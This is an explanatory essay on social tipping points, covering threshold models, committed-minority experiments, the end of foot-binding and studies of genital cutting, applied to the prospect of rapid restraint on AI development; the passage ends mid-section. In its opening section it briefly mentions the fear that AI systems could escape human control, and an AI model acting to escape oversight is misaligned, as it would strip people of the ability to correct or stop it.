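# Social tipping points and the prospect of a rapid turn to restraint on AI

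## What a social tipping point is

A social tipping point is a level of support, adoption or cost beyond which a social change spreads without the steady effort it needed before. Each person who takes up the new custom, product or policy then makes it easier, cheaper or more attractive for someone else to follow. The phrase entered American research on racial segregation in the 1950s. Climate researchers have since argued that governments and campaigners could set off such changes deliberately, and so cut carbon emissions much faster than gradual persuasion would.

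Could something similar happen with artificial intelligence, and if so, how? Restraint on AI means a binding or widely observed limit on developing more powerful AI, from a slower pace to a full halt. Some people seek it because they expect AI systems to become capable enough to escape human control, or to give their owners unchecked power, before anyone has a reliable way to prevent it. AI advances month by month and treaties usually take years, so societies might turn to restraint only after it had become impractical, for instance because the means to build dangerous systems had spread too widely.

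Nobody has yet seen a rapid turn to restraint on AI, so the evidence has to come from rapid changes elsewhere and from any early signs in the AI disputes since 2023. The changes elsewhere include the end of some harmful customs, the spread of electric cars, the ozone treaty of 1987 and the Covid-19 restrictions of March 2020. Comparing these cases requires a clear idea of how a change starts to reinforce itself.

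### Thresholds in a crowd

The standard account comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which considers choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. His running example is a riot, in which each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows. Each person has a threshold, the share of others who must act before they will act too. Someone who would throw a stone alone has a threshold of 0, while a cautious citizen might have one of 80 percent.

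Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

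He also tried a more realistic spread of thresholds, a bell curve with an average of 25. As long as the thresholds cluster closely around that average, no more than about six people riot. Once the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average hasn't changed. So what people want on average, which is about the best a poll can measure, determines the outcome much less than one would think.

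Real crowds are less finely balanced because people make mistakes. If one bystander with a high threshold had joined the altered crowd by accident, both people with threshold 2 would have followed, and the riot would have grown to 100 people after all. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members act against their own thresholds about 3 percent of the time. Without such errors, and at Granovetter's critical spread, a quarter of the cascades (chains of adoptions in which each pushes others past their thresholds) reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the errors, crowds of 100 converged on full participation within about 25 rounds, and crowds of 1,000 within ten rounds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, which is a concern for forecasting restraint on AI because the most important decisions may lie with a handful of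 companies and governments.

Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) examined how separate individual choices could divide American neighbourhoods so sharply by race. In his model, white residents differ in the share of black neighbours they will accept. When the least tolerant leave and black families buy their houses, the share rises past the limit of somewhat more tolerant residents, who leave in turn. The political scientist Morton Grodzins had written in 1957 of a "tipping point" for white Americans, and cited 20 percent as a common estimate for some eastern cities. In Schelling's analysis, the tipping point could be quite different from the typical resident's limit, depending on how tolerance varied across the population and who was waiting to move in.

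Later data support him on this. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein used census figures from 1970 to 2000 and found tipping-like departures of white residents in most cities, at minority shares that ranged from 5 to 20 percent depending on the city. The threshold may also change over time. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of tipping research across the sciences, Krueger, Halder and colleagues report that more recent data link neighbourhood tipping less to racial attitudes and more to whether residents could find housing elsewhere.

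### The curve and the diagonal

Granovetter's model fits in one line. Let x be the share of a population that has already adopted a behaviour, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x. Those people have seen enough others act, so:

adoption in the next period = F(x)

The graph of F is a curve that rises from left to right, and it can be compared with the diagonal line y = x. Adoption grows where the curve lies above the diagonal, because more people are willing to act than are acting. If people can leave as well as join, adoption shrinks where the curve lies below the diagonal, because fewer are willing to act than are acting. Adoption stops changing only where the curve and the diagonal meet.

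A meeting point is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, because adoption then returns to that point after a small disturbance. If the curve passes from below the diagonal to above it, the meeting point is a tipping point. Adoption falls to the lower stable level if it starts slightly below the tipping point, and rises without help to the higher one if it starts slightly above.

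Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, used the example F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, an S-shaped curve in which most people have middling thresholds. It meets the diagonal at zero, one half and one, so the tipping point is one half. If a committed minority with share s holds to the new behaviour whatever others do, next period's adoption becomes s + (1 − s)F(x), which raises the left end of the curve.

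| Committed share | Where adoption ends | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | about 17% | about 33% |
| 11% | about 22% | about 28% |
| 12% | 100% | none left |

As the committed share grows, the low resting place and the tipping point move towards each other. They merge when the committed share is one ninth and adoption is one quarter. Above one ninth, the cascade carries adoption from one quarter to the whole group. One ninth is the critical mass in this example, meaning the smallest committed minority that can bring about adoption by everyone.

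The figure depends entirely on the curve. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) puts the usual estimates for social conventions at 20 to 30 percent, which includes a well-known laboratory result of about 25 percent. A cascade also doesn't have to reach everyone. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) divides the population into people who certainly act, people who act if enough others do, and people who never will. In one of its simulations, 56 percent of people were open to acting. When each of them needed only a fifth of their contacts to act first, a committed minority of about 5 percent set off a cascade through nearly all of that group. When each needed half, no committed minority of any size set one off.

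A society can also pass a tipping point without a committed minority. Schelling noted that moving from one stable state to another often takes either a large shock or concerted action, in which enough people agree to move together. A treaty is a form of concerted action, and supporters of restraint on AI may have to rely on one if no company or government will go first.

### Why some changes stay

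The same picture explains hysteresis, the property that undoing a change takes a larger push than would have prevented it. The word comes from the study of magnetized iron. Take the example in which 12 percent commit themselves and everyone follows. Beforehand, talking one person in a hundred out of that commitment would have been enough to stall the change at 22 percent. Afterwards, all 12 percent could give up their special commitment and nothing would happen, because each person still sees everyone else acting. With no committed people at all, adoption would have to fall below one half before the decline fed on itself. (Ishikawa and Fontanari do not let anyone leave once they have joined; the return journey applies their curve to people who can change their minds.)

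Hysteresis requires a curve that crosses the diagonal several times. With a single crossing, adoption drifts back as soon as the push ends, so a sudden change may not last. Researchers disagree on whether a change must last to count as tipping. Krueger and colleagues contrast one definition that includes gradual change with another that requires feedback, a threshold and persistence. Hysteresis could make a settled practice of restraint on AI hard to reverse, but it could do the same for an economy's existing dependence on ever more powerful systems.

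### People, prices and governments

Granovetter's thresholds are measured by how many other people have already acted. In the cases relevant to AI, thresholds can also be measured in two other quantities, and the three are easy to confuse.

- **The number of others acting.** A family may give up a custom once enough of its neighbours have done so, or an engineer may sign a public letter once enough colleagues have signed. The feedback runs through safety in numbers, reputation or the plain convenience of doing what everybody else does.
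- **The relative cost of an alternative.** A driver may buy an electric car because it has become the cheaper car, without caring who else owns one. The threshold here is cost parity, the point at which a new technology costs buyers no more than the one it replaces. Feedback arises when sales lead to larger factories and lower prices.
- **The number of governments that have adopted a policy.** A government may act once enough others have, because it copies them, learns from their results or comes under pressure. Political scientists call this policy diffusion. The survey *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists work by Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins on the spread of market-oriented policies among the applications of threshold models.

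The difference matters when applying lessons from one field to another. A product's price can fall until people buy it out of self-interest, but a developer that slows down gives up revenue and competitive position, and it gives up less mainly if its rivals slow down too. Governments are few and very unequal in influence, so fifty countries without a leading AI developer could adopt a limit without changing the pace of development much.

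### Hidden preferences

Thresholds are hard to observe, and people sometimes hide them on purpose. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real view because the opposite view seems to prevail. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In his model, each citizen publicly supports either the government or the opposition. One person's choice has almost no effect on who rules, so citizens choose based on the rewards and punishments for each public position and the discomfort of professing a view they do not hold. As the opposition appears to grow, supporting it becomes safer. Those who dislike the government most switch first, which makes it safer for others to follow.

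Kuran described several imaginary societies in which everyone publicly supports the government, so they look the same from outside. In one, no revolution is possible. In another, opposition would grow by itself to 80 percent of the population once people believed that more than half opposed the government. In a third, it would grow to 100 percent once people believed that slightly more than 20 percent did.

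His main evidence is the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. In a study from September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

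This is strong evidence of surprise but weaker evidence for the cause, since nobody had measured what Iranians privately thought beforehand. The theory also offers little help to a forecaster, because the public can look equally calm whether or not a large hidden opposition exists. Private discontent is not enough either. In Kuran's model, a shift in private views can prepare a revolution but cannot start one until something changes what people expect of each other or what they stand to lose. An apparent lack of support for restraint on AI therefore does not rule out a sudden turn to restraint, but it gives no reason to expect one.

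### Five questions for any precedent

Whether an episode tells us anything about rapid restraint on AI depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **How small was the trigger?** A change that needed a majority from the start, or a huge shock, is a poor model for a campaign that has neither.
2. **What made the change feed on itself?** Many changes spread quickly only because a government or a company kept pushing. Tipping requires reinforcing feedback, a loop in which adoption makes further adoption easier, cheaper or more attractive.
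3. **How long did it take?** A tipping point can exist and still be too slow to matter. In most of the simulated populations that Shymanski and colleagues studied, a committed minority always won given enough time, so they turned to measuring the time. The more the committed members moved about among the others, the sooner everyone adopted.
4. **Did it last once the push ended?** Here hysteresis separates a new settled state from a temporary mobilization.
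5. **Did it restrain the thing it was meant to restrain?** Threshold models count adopters and leave the effects of adoption aside. Every town in a region could ban an activity while the activity itself moved to the next region and carried on.

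## Laboratory conventions overturned by a committed minority

A laboratory experiment can start many similar groups and vary only the size of the committed minority, which is impossible with historical movements. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used this method to study a coordination norm, a rule that people follow mainly because others follow it. The experiment is the main source of the popular claim that 25 percent of a population is enough to change the rest.

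### The naming experiment

The researchers recruited 194 people over the internet and randomly assigned them to ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each meeting, two randomly chosen members simultaneously typed a name for the face, without knowing who their partner was. Each won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Both then saw each other's answers and moved on to another random partner. Nobody knew how large the group was or earned anything for group-wide agreement, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

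At that point, participants the researchers had planted in the group all switched to a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended. These committed minorities made up 15 to 35 percent of their groups. Each of the five trials had two groups of the same size, one with a minority below 25 percent and the other with a minority of 25 percent or more.

All five of the smaller minorities failed. On average, only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name in the final round, and converts tended to drift back to the old one. Each of the five larger minorities won over most of its group. Those of 25 to 27 percent converted 72 to 100 percent of the others by the end, and one of 31 percent converted everyone. In one trial, a single extra planted member made the difference between failure and success.

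Ten groups is a small sample, but every minority of 25 percent or more succeeded and every minority of 21 percent or less failed, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. The threshold in this game probably lies between those two figures. However, the trials lasted only about 45 rounds on average, with roughly one meeting per member in each round, and a minority that needed longer would have counted as a failure. The planted members also kept pushing the new name until the last round, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have survived without them.

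### How memory sets the threshold

Centola and colleagues expected a threshold near 25 percent because they had a model of how players learn. It works as follows.

1. Two players meet at random. One speaks and the other listens.
2. The speaker looks back over the last M names it heard as a listener and says the most frequent one, since that name is the most likely to match.
3. The listener remembers the new observation and forgets the oldest.
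4. Committed players ignore their memories and always say the new name.

Everyone else starts with only the old name in memory. With M between 9 and 13, the rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of the real players' choices.

With M = 12 and a committed minority of 25 percent, the new name at first makes up a quarter of the names a player hears, or about three of the last 12. To switch, the player must have heard it at least seven times, or six times and then win a coin toss to break the tie. The chance of that is only about 3.4 percent. But the few players who switch also start saying the new name, which raises its share of all names heard from 25 to 27.6 percent. The chance of switching then rises to 5.4 percent, which raises the share again.

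This is the earlier formula for a committed minority, s + (1 − s)F(x), but F(x) is now the chance that most of a player's 12 memories are of the new name when that name makes up a share x of all names heard. The table shows the calculation step by step for four sizes of minority. The calculation treats the 12 memories as independent draws and replaces all of them at each step.

| Committed share | Others using the new name after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
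|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 24% | 3% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| 25% | 3% | 9% | 15% | 100% |
| 30% | 8% | 81% | 100% | 100% |

The threshold in this simplified version is 24.2 percent. Centola and colleagues found the same figure when they simulated the full model with populations of 1,000 to 100,000. Adoption looks much the same for the first few steps with minorities of 24 and 25 percent, but the outcomes are opposite, so early adoption figures would have been a poor guide to the result.

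The length of memory matters because a short memory is easily swayed by luck. Suppose the new name makes up a quarter of everything people hear. It will dominate someone's last four meetings about 16 percent of the time, the last 12 about 3 percent of the time, and the last 100 practically never. The critical mass therefore rises with M. In the simulations it was just over 10 percent for M = 4 and about 40 percent for M = 100. (In the simplified version, M = 4 gives exactly the curve 3x² − 2x³, whose critical mass is one ninth.)

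For this reason, Centola and colleagues wrote that 25 percent is "not expected to be a universal value". The figure applies to people who judge by about a dozen recent encounters, and nobody has measured an equivalent M for a long-standing habit or a company's business strategy. The university's own press release, Sloane's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, left out this caveat and applied the figure to "any kind of movement or initiative", and campaigners have since used it in much the same way.

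In the model's simulated groups of 1,000, even a committed half of the population hadn't converted everyone else after 20 rounds. After 100 rounds, nearly every minority above the threshold had. Once everyone remembers only the new name, bringing back the old one would take another committed minority of about a quarter of the population.

### Where the 10 percent figure comes from

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) is the source of another often-quoted number, 10 percent, which comes from a mathematical model rather than an experiment with people. In the model, a person can hold the old opinion, the new one, or both. A speaker voices one of their opinions, chosen at random if they hold two. If the listener already holds the voiced opinion, both people drop the other one. Otherwise, the listener adds the voiced opinion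 to their own. Committed people never change their opinion.

The threshold in this model is 9.79 percent, which is low because people change their opinions so easily. After hearing the new opinion once, someone starts voicing it half the time, and after a single successful match they drop the old one. No one considers how common each opinion has been. Xie and colleagues intended the model for cases in which people lose little by changing their minds or do so without deliberation.

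The 2018 model differs from the 10 percent model only in how players choose what to say, so that choice explains the whole gap between 10 and 24 percent. The experiment favours the higher figure for the naming game, because a minority of 21 percent failed. Centola and colleagues thought their result agreed better with studies of women in corporate leadership, which had suggested a critical mass of about 30 percent. The threshold in the 10 percent model can also be higher when people vary in how firmly they are committed. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer by Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the experiment, gives a range of 10 to 40 percent for that case.

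The 2011 model does clearly show how much the threshold matters for timing. When the minority is above it, the time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a group a thousand times larger needs a modest number of extra rounds. Below the threshold, the time grows exponentially with the population. A minority that is too small might still win by luck in a group of 50, but in a country of millions that would take practically forever.

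### Networks, movement and group meetings

In both models anyone can meet anyone, whereas people mostly deal with the same colleagues, friends and neighbours. Limiting who could meet made little difference in Centola and colleagues' simulations on sparse random networks, where the threshold fell slightly but stayed above 20 percent.

Movement made a much larger difference in the 2026 simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, in which ordinary members follow the majority among their neighbours. Committed members who stayed in place had to make up about 28 to 40 percent of the population to bring adoption to half. Those who regularly swapped places with their neighbours had to make up only about 8 to 19 percent. A committed person who stays put reaches only the same few neighbours and is outnumbered by their other contacts, while one who moves can start small clusters of converts in many places.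 Longer memories raised the threshold here too, though each extra step of memory added less than the one before. Doubling the committed share cut the time to full adoption to roughly a third. The simulated members had no preferences, vested interests or fear of sanctions, so the results show which factors matter but not what the threshold would be in a real society.

In some models, a very small minority is enough to overturn a convention. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) extended the 10 percent model to conversations among several people and tested it on records of real contacts, including face-to-face contacts in a French high school. In one setting, a single committed person among 327, or 0.3 percent, converted everyone in 95 percent of runs.

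The lone campaigner could succeed because people were reluctant to settle on one name. When a group could have agreed on a name, its members dropped the alternative only about a third of the time. If they always dropped it, the campaigner failed, because each conversation among the majority wiped out the new name wherever it had started to spread. If they almost never dropped it, both names survived. In larger groups, everyone present was less likely to know the new name already, which the model required for an agreement, but each agreement converted more people at once. As a result, very small and very large groups favoured the minority more than medium-sized ones did.

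In these models, thresholds can fall anywhere from a fraction of a percent to nearly half. All of the models can produce a threshold, and they share some of the factors that raise or lower it. Estimating the threshold for a particular dispute would require measuring how the people in it remember, meet and decide.

### Groups of language models

In later experiments, reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a similar game in place of humans, usually in groups of 24. Each copy received the rules and a record of its last five meetings, then chose a letter. Players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The instructions did not mention that the player belonged to a larger group. With ten letters to choose from, groups built from three of the four models tested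 agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups built from the fourth took somewhat longer.

The researchers then limited the choice to Q or M. Copies with no memory of earlier meetings chose the two about equally often. Yet groups of every model settled on M more often than on Q, and for two of the models they settled on M in all 40 runs. The preference appeared only after a few meetings, because copies with a mixed record of successes and failures tended to choose M. To find the critical mass, the researchers started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed copies that always chose the other.

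| Model | Group size | Committed copies needed to overturn M | Committed copies needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human result in both directions. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed copies, while Llama 2 needed a committed majority to overturn M. These are old models, and Flint Ashery and colleagues did not present them as stand-ins for people. But a follow-up, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in four other models. For one pair of words, a committed minority of 3 percent could move a population of DeepSeek copies from the first word to the second, while the reverse took more than 63 percent. The threshold also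 varied with population size until the population was large.

So a population has a separate critical mass for each pair of options and each direction of change, and a small advantage for one option can move the threshold a long way. In the human experiment, the researchers made the two names about as evenly matched as they could.

### What the naming game left out

Players had no reason to prefer the old name to "Mary", because a match on either one paid 10 cents. An AI developer that joins a slowdown gives up sales and possibly its lead, so it would still prefer the old behaviour even if many others had changed.

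Centola and colleagues tested unequal rewards only in simulation. Each simulated player multiplied the reward for each name by how often they had recently heard it, and chose the name with the higher result. A committed minority could still win when the established name earned twice as much, but it had to be much larger, although the paper describes the increase needed when players favour the old convention as marginal. A player would switch only after hearing the new name in more than two thirds of recent meetings, which puts the threshold at about 43 percent in the simplified calculation with M = 12. When the new name earned twice as much, less than 10 percent was enough. Sloane's press release described this test as though the researchers had doubled and tripled the payments to real participants. Later experiments examined the problem properly, using players who wanted different things.

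The planted members also had an unusually easy job, since they were following instructions and had no stake in the winnings. In early meetings, someone playing with their own money in a 25 percent minority would fail to match about three times out of four and lose an average of 5 cents per meeting, while everyone who kept to the old name would gain about 5 cents. A quarter of the public telling a pollster they favour a change is therefore very different from a quarter acting on the new rule at their own expense while most people still follow the old one.

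Finally, nobody in the experiment organized to defend the old name. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) added such defenders to the 10 percent model. In a simulated network of 200 people where 10 percent would never give up the old opinion, a committed minority of 10 percent for the new one had converted only about 5 percent of the population after 2,500 time steps. A minority of 12.5 percent won over most of the network within 250 steps. The tipping point disappeared once the defenders exceeded about 16 percent of the population. Adding people to the committed minority then still gained some ground, but no number of them set off a cascade.

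## Harmful customs that people have reasons to keep

In the naming experiment, nobody had a reason to prefer one name over another. Real customs usually have defenders, so the result applies to them only if tipping can still happen when people want different things. Researchers have examined that question most closely for foot-binding in China and female genital cutting in parts of Africa, two practices that injure girls.

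### Foot-binding and the marriage pledge

Foot-binding began when a girl was about six to eight. Her family bent her smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped, day and night, to mould it to about four inches long. By one estimate, a tenth of girls died from it. The custom lasted about a thousand years, and in 1835 it affected 50 to 80 percent of Chinese women, depending on the place. The Manchu emperors banned it in 1665 and again in 1847, without success.

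It then ended quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, the share with bound feet went from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These figures presumably describe successive generations of girls, since many older women would still have had bound feet in 1919.)

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that foot-binding was a coordination norm. Parents bound their daughters' feet because a proper marriage required it, so even parents who thought the custom useless would have hurt their daughters' marriage prospects by stopping alone. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons guaranteed the members' daughters some possible husbands, which made it safer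 to leave their feet unbound. Chinese reformers adopted the method, and an association they founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

Mackie explained the effect of the pledges in four steps.

1. Some fairly small number of families would be better off pledging together, even if everyone else kept binding. Their children would have fewer partners to choose from, but their daughters would be healthy.
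2. The tipping point is higher. Only there would a family outside the association also do better by stopping.
3. The members campaign against the custom, explaining its harms and pointing out that the rest of the world does without it. As opinions of bound feet worsen, families need to see fewer others stop before they stop too, so the tipping point falls.
4. Once the tipping point is below the number of families already in the association, the rest of the marriage market follows.

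Suppose that 20 families in a district of 100 can benefit from a pledge, and that the tipping point is 35 families. The 20 could keep their promise for years without converting anyone. If their campaign lowered the tipping point to 19, everyone would follow, even though the association had gained no members. Marriage markets overlap, so one district could tip the next. This is why 300,000 members might have been enough in a country of roughly 400 million people.

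The anthropologist Hill Gates argued instead that foot-binding declined when cheap factory goods displaced useful work that girls could do with bound feet, such as making cloth at home. She found that the custom had been most common where girls could do such work, and the women in her survey almost never recalled hearing any campaign against it. Mackie replied that the reformers could have influenced country people indirectly, through the example of the elite.

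Both explanations are consistent with a rapid end, so the speed alone cannot show which is right. If Gates is right, a change in relative costs ended foot-binding in much of the countryside, and the pledges mattered mainly in the cities. Either way, the custom did not return after the campaigns ended. The new Nationalist government banned it in 1912, and this time the ban worked in many places, probably because influential people had already turned against it.

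### The same remedy for genital cutting

Mackie proposed using pledges against female genital cutting, which he thought families continued for the same reason. His best evidence of a trap was a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 percent of the women thought the practice should be abolished, yet 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters. Among the men, 58 percent favoured abolition and 50 percent planned to continue. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning in Malicounda, had invented the same kind of pledge without having heard of the theory, and that it was spreading to other villages.

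A simple model shows why a coordination norm could end this way. Suppose families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage worth b succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. Cutting a daughter costs her family c, which includes her pain and the risks to her health. If a share x of families cut their daughters, the expected payoffs are:

cutting = xb − c

not cutting = (1 − x)b

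The two are equal when x = (b + c)/2b. So once a share (b − c)/2b of families has stopped, the others gain by stopping too. If the cost is a fifth of the value of a marriage, that share is 40 percent. If parents learn that the harm is three times as great as they thought, the share falls to 20 percent.

Development agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that follow this logic. Staff persuade families in a community one by one, then hold a festival at which those families publicly declare that they have given up the custom. The organizers hope everyone else will see that the marriage market has changed and give it up too.

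### A test in 45 Sudanese communities

If genital cutting is a coordination norm, the share of girls who are cut should be near 0 or 100 percent in almost every community. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested this prediction in the Sudanese state of Gezira.

The researchers needed a measure that didn't rely on what parents told strangers. Families in Gezira usually have girls cut before they start school at six, often the summer before, and put henna on a girl's feet only on that occasion. The henna stays on the toenails for weeks. In June and July 2013, the researchers sent photographers and doctors to one school in each of 45 communities, where they saw about 2,300 girls entering their first year. The photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and the doctors added a question about cutting to the usual medical examination.

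One community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. The rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap. The manuscript version, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, reports that a statistical model with two types of community fitted the data far worse than one in which every community had its own rate. Families who cut their daughters often lived next door to families who didn't.

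The researchers considered whether each community could have contained two separate marriage markets, one for each practice. They asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. Every community had people who said yes and people who said no, and in an extended version of the model no such mixture would be stable. They also tested how quickly 2,260 adults associated pictures of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. The scores formed a single cluster centred close to neutral, whereas two opposed camps should have produced two clusters.

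This is strong evidence against the simple model in Gezira. The model predicts quick changes, so although a single round of measurements might find some communities halfway through one, it would be strange to find 44 at once. The finding is weaker evidence about other places, or about whether pledges work. "We did not test interventions in this study," Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar. The researchers also did not conclude that marriage prospects were irrelevant, since some families in every community said they mattered.

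### Whom to persuade first

Families who want to fit in with their neighbours may still disagree about the custom itself. One mother fears infection, while another believes cutting will make her daughter a respectable woman. Both might follow a large enough majority, but they have different thresholds. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, studied how such differences affect a campaign that can persuade only some of the population.

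Suppose ten families, numbered 1 to 10, all practise cutting. Family 1 will stop once one other family has stopped, family 2 once two others have, and so on. Family 10 will never follow, because there are only nine others. A campaign can persuade three families to stop regardless of what anyone else does.

| Families persuaded | Families that then follow | Total that stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | none | 3 |
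| 2, 5 and 8 | 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 8 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 1 to 7 | 10 |

If the campaign persuades families 1, 2 and 3, nobody else stops, because family 4 needs to see four others stop and sees only three. If it starts with families 8, 9 and 10 instead, families 1, 2 and 3 follow their example at once, which makes six, and the rest soon join them. In this example, the total number of families that stop always equals the number of the most resistant family persuaded. Persuading three families chosen at random would produce an average total of 8.25.

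Programmes against genital cutting have traditionally done the opposite, working with the people and communities most open to giving it up. Vogt told the University of Zurich's news service that public declarations might have little or no effect on the remaining families, who had private reasons for cutting. A pledge to slow AI development would have the same weakness if only the companies already most worried about the technology signed it.

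The drawback of starting with the most resistant people is that they are hard to persuade. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, participants who most favoured cutting beforehand were the least likely to change their minds. If nothing can persuade families 6 to 10, no choice of three families gets the total above five. A random selection is more dependable in practice. In the simulations, it also worked better when people associated mainly with others who shared their views, because it put a few converts in every social circle.

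Sometimes the choice of whom to persuade hardly matters. Suppose one family has a threshold of 1 and the others have thresholds of 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10. If a campaign persuades the three easiest families, only those three change. If it persuades the three hardest, four change. It would have to persuade the five hardest, half the population, before the rest followed. In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, people's attitudes before the campaign also affected the result more than the campaign's size or choice of targets. When most people started out resistant, few others followed the people it persuaded, whatever the campaigners did.

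### Staying with a norm that nobody wants

Agreement doesn't guarantee change either. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,020 students in San Diego, divided into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, randomly paired players chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the players' rewards changed, one player at a time, until everyone preferred green. When paired players chose different colours, both paid a penalty. Each player's penalty was larger the more people in the group were choosing the other colour, so the first players to switch paid the most.

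Let b be the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour and p the largest possible penalty. The tipping point is then:

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

In the basic version, b was about 14 percent of p, which put the tipping point at 43 percent. The researchers predicted that groups would change on their own only if the tipping point was below about 35 percent. They ran nine versions of the game with six groups each.

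| Version | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour players preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
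| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. Each version had six groups, so the difference between three successes and five may be luck, but the difference between none and five probably isn't.

The poll's effect is the most surprising result. The poll changed nobody's rewards, and it revealed little about preferences that players couldn't have worked out, because they all knew how fast the rewards were changing. Hidden preferences, as Kuran describes them, therefore can't explain why the basic groups were stuck. Players knew that most others wanted green but not when they would act on it, and the poll gave them a shared moment to start. Instant feedback had the opposite effect in most groups. Would-be leaders quickly saw that hardly anyone had joined them, and they made fewer attempts.

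Players who set the penalty themselves raised it over time, especially after paying a large one. They seem to have wanted to avoid the costs of a transition, and the higher penalties prevented one. Outside the laboratory, people also sometimes punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves privately dislike. The review *Modelling social norms* lists this among the reasons such norms survive.

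Most of the players who led the change would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded. These leaders tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity. Rewarding them produced more early attempts, but half the groups still failed to change because the reward gave no incentive to the slightly more cautious players whose support the leaders needed next.

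### When a choice becomes a badge

In 1956, a council of local male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many residents saw the council as a tool of the colonial government. Over the next three years thousands defied the ban, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. A practice can become a way for people to show which side they are on, and pressure from the other side then gives them more reason to keep it.

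In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) tested a mild version of this in the United States between late October and mid-December 2020, around the presidential election. They recruited 566 Democrats and 235 Republicans and put them in online groups of 12, each with members of only one party. Players met in random pairs and earned more if they made the same choice. In some groups the two options were the symbols @ and #. In the others they were pictures of Trump and Biden, both looking triumphant. The pictures had no effect on the payments.

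Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payments for a random subset of its members, who now earned more from the other option whatever their partners did. The rest still earned the most by matching their partners. In the groups with neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the people paid to make it, reaching 69 percent of the possible maximum. If half of a group had received the new payments, for example, about 85 percent of the group would have ended up on the new option.

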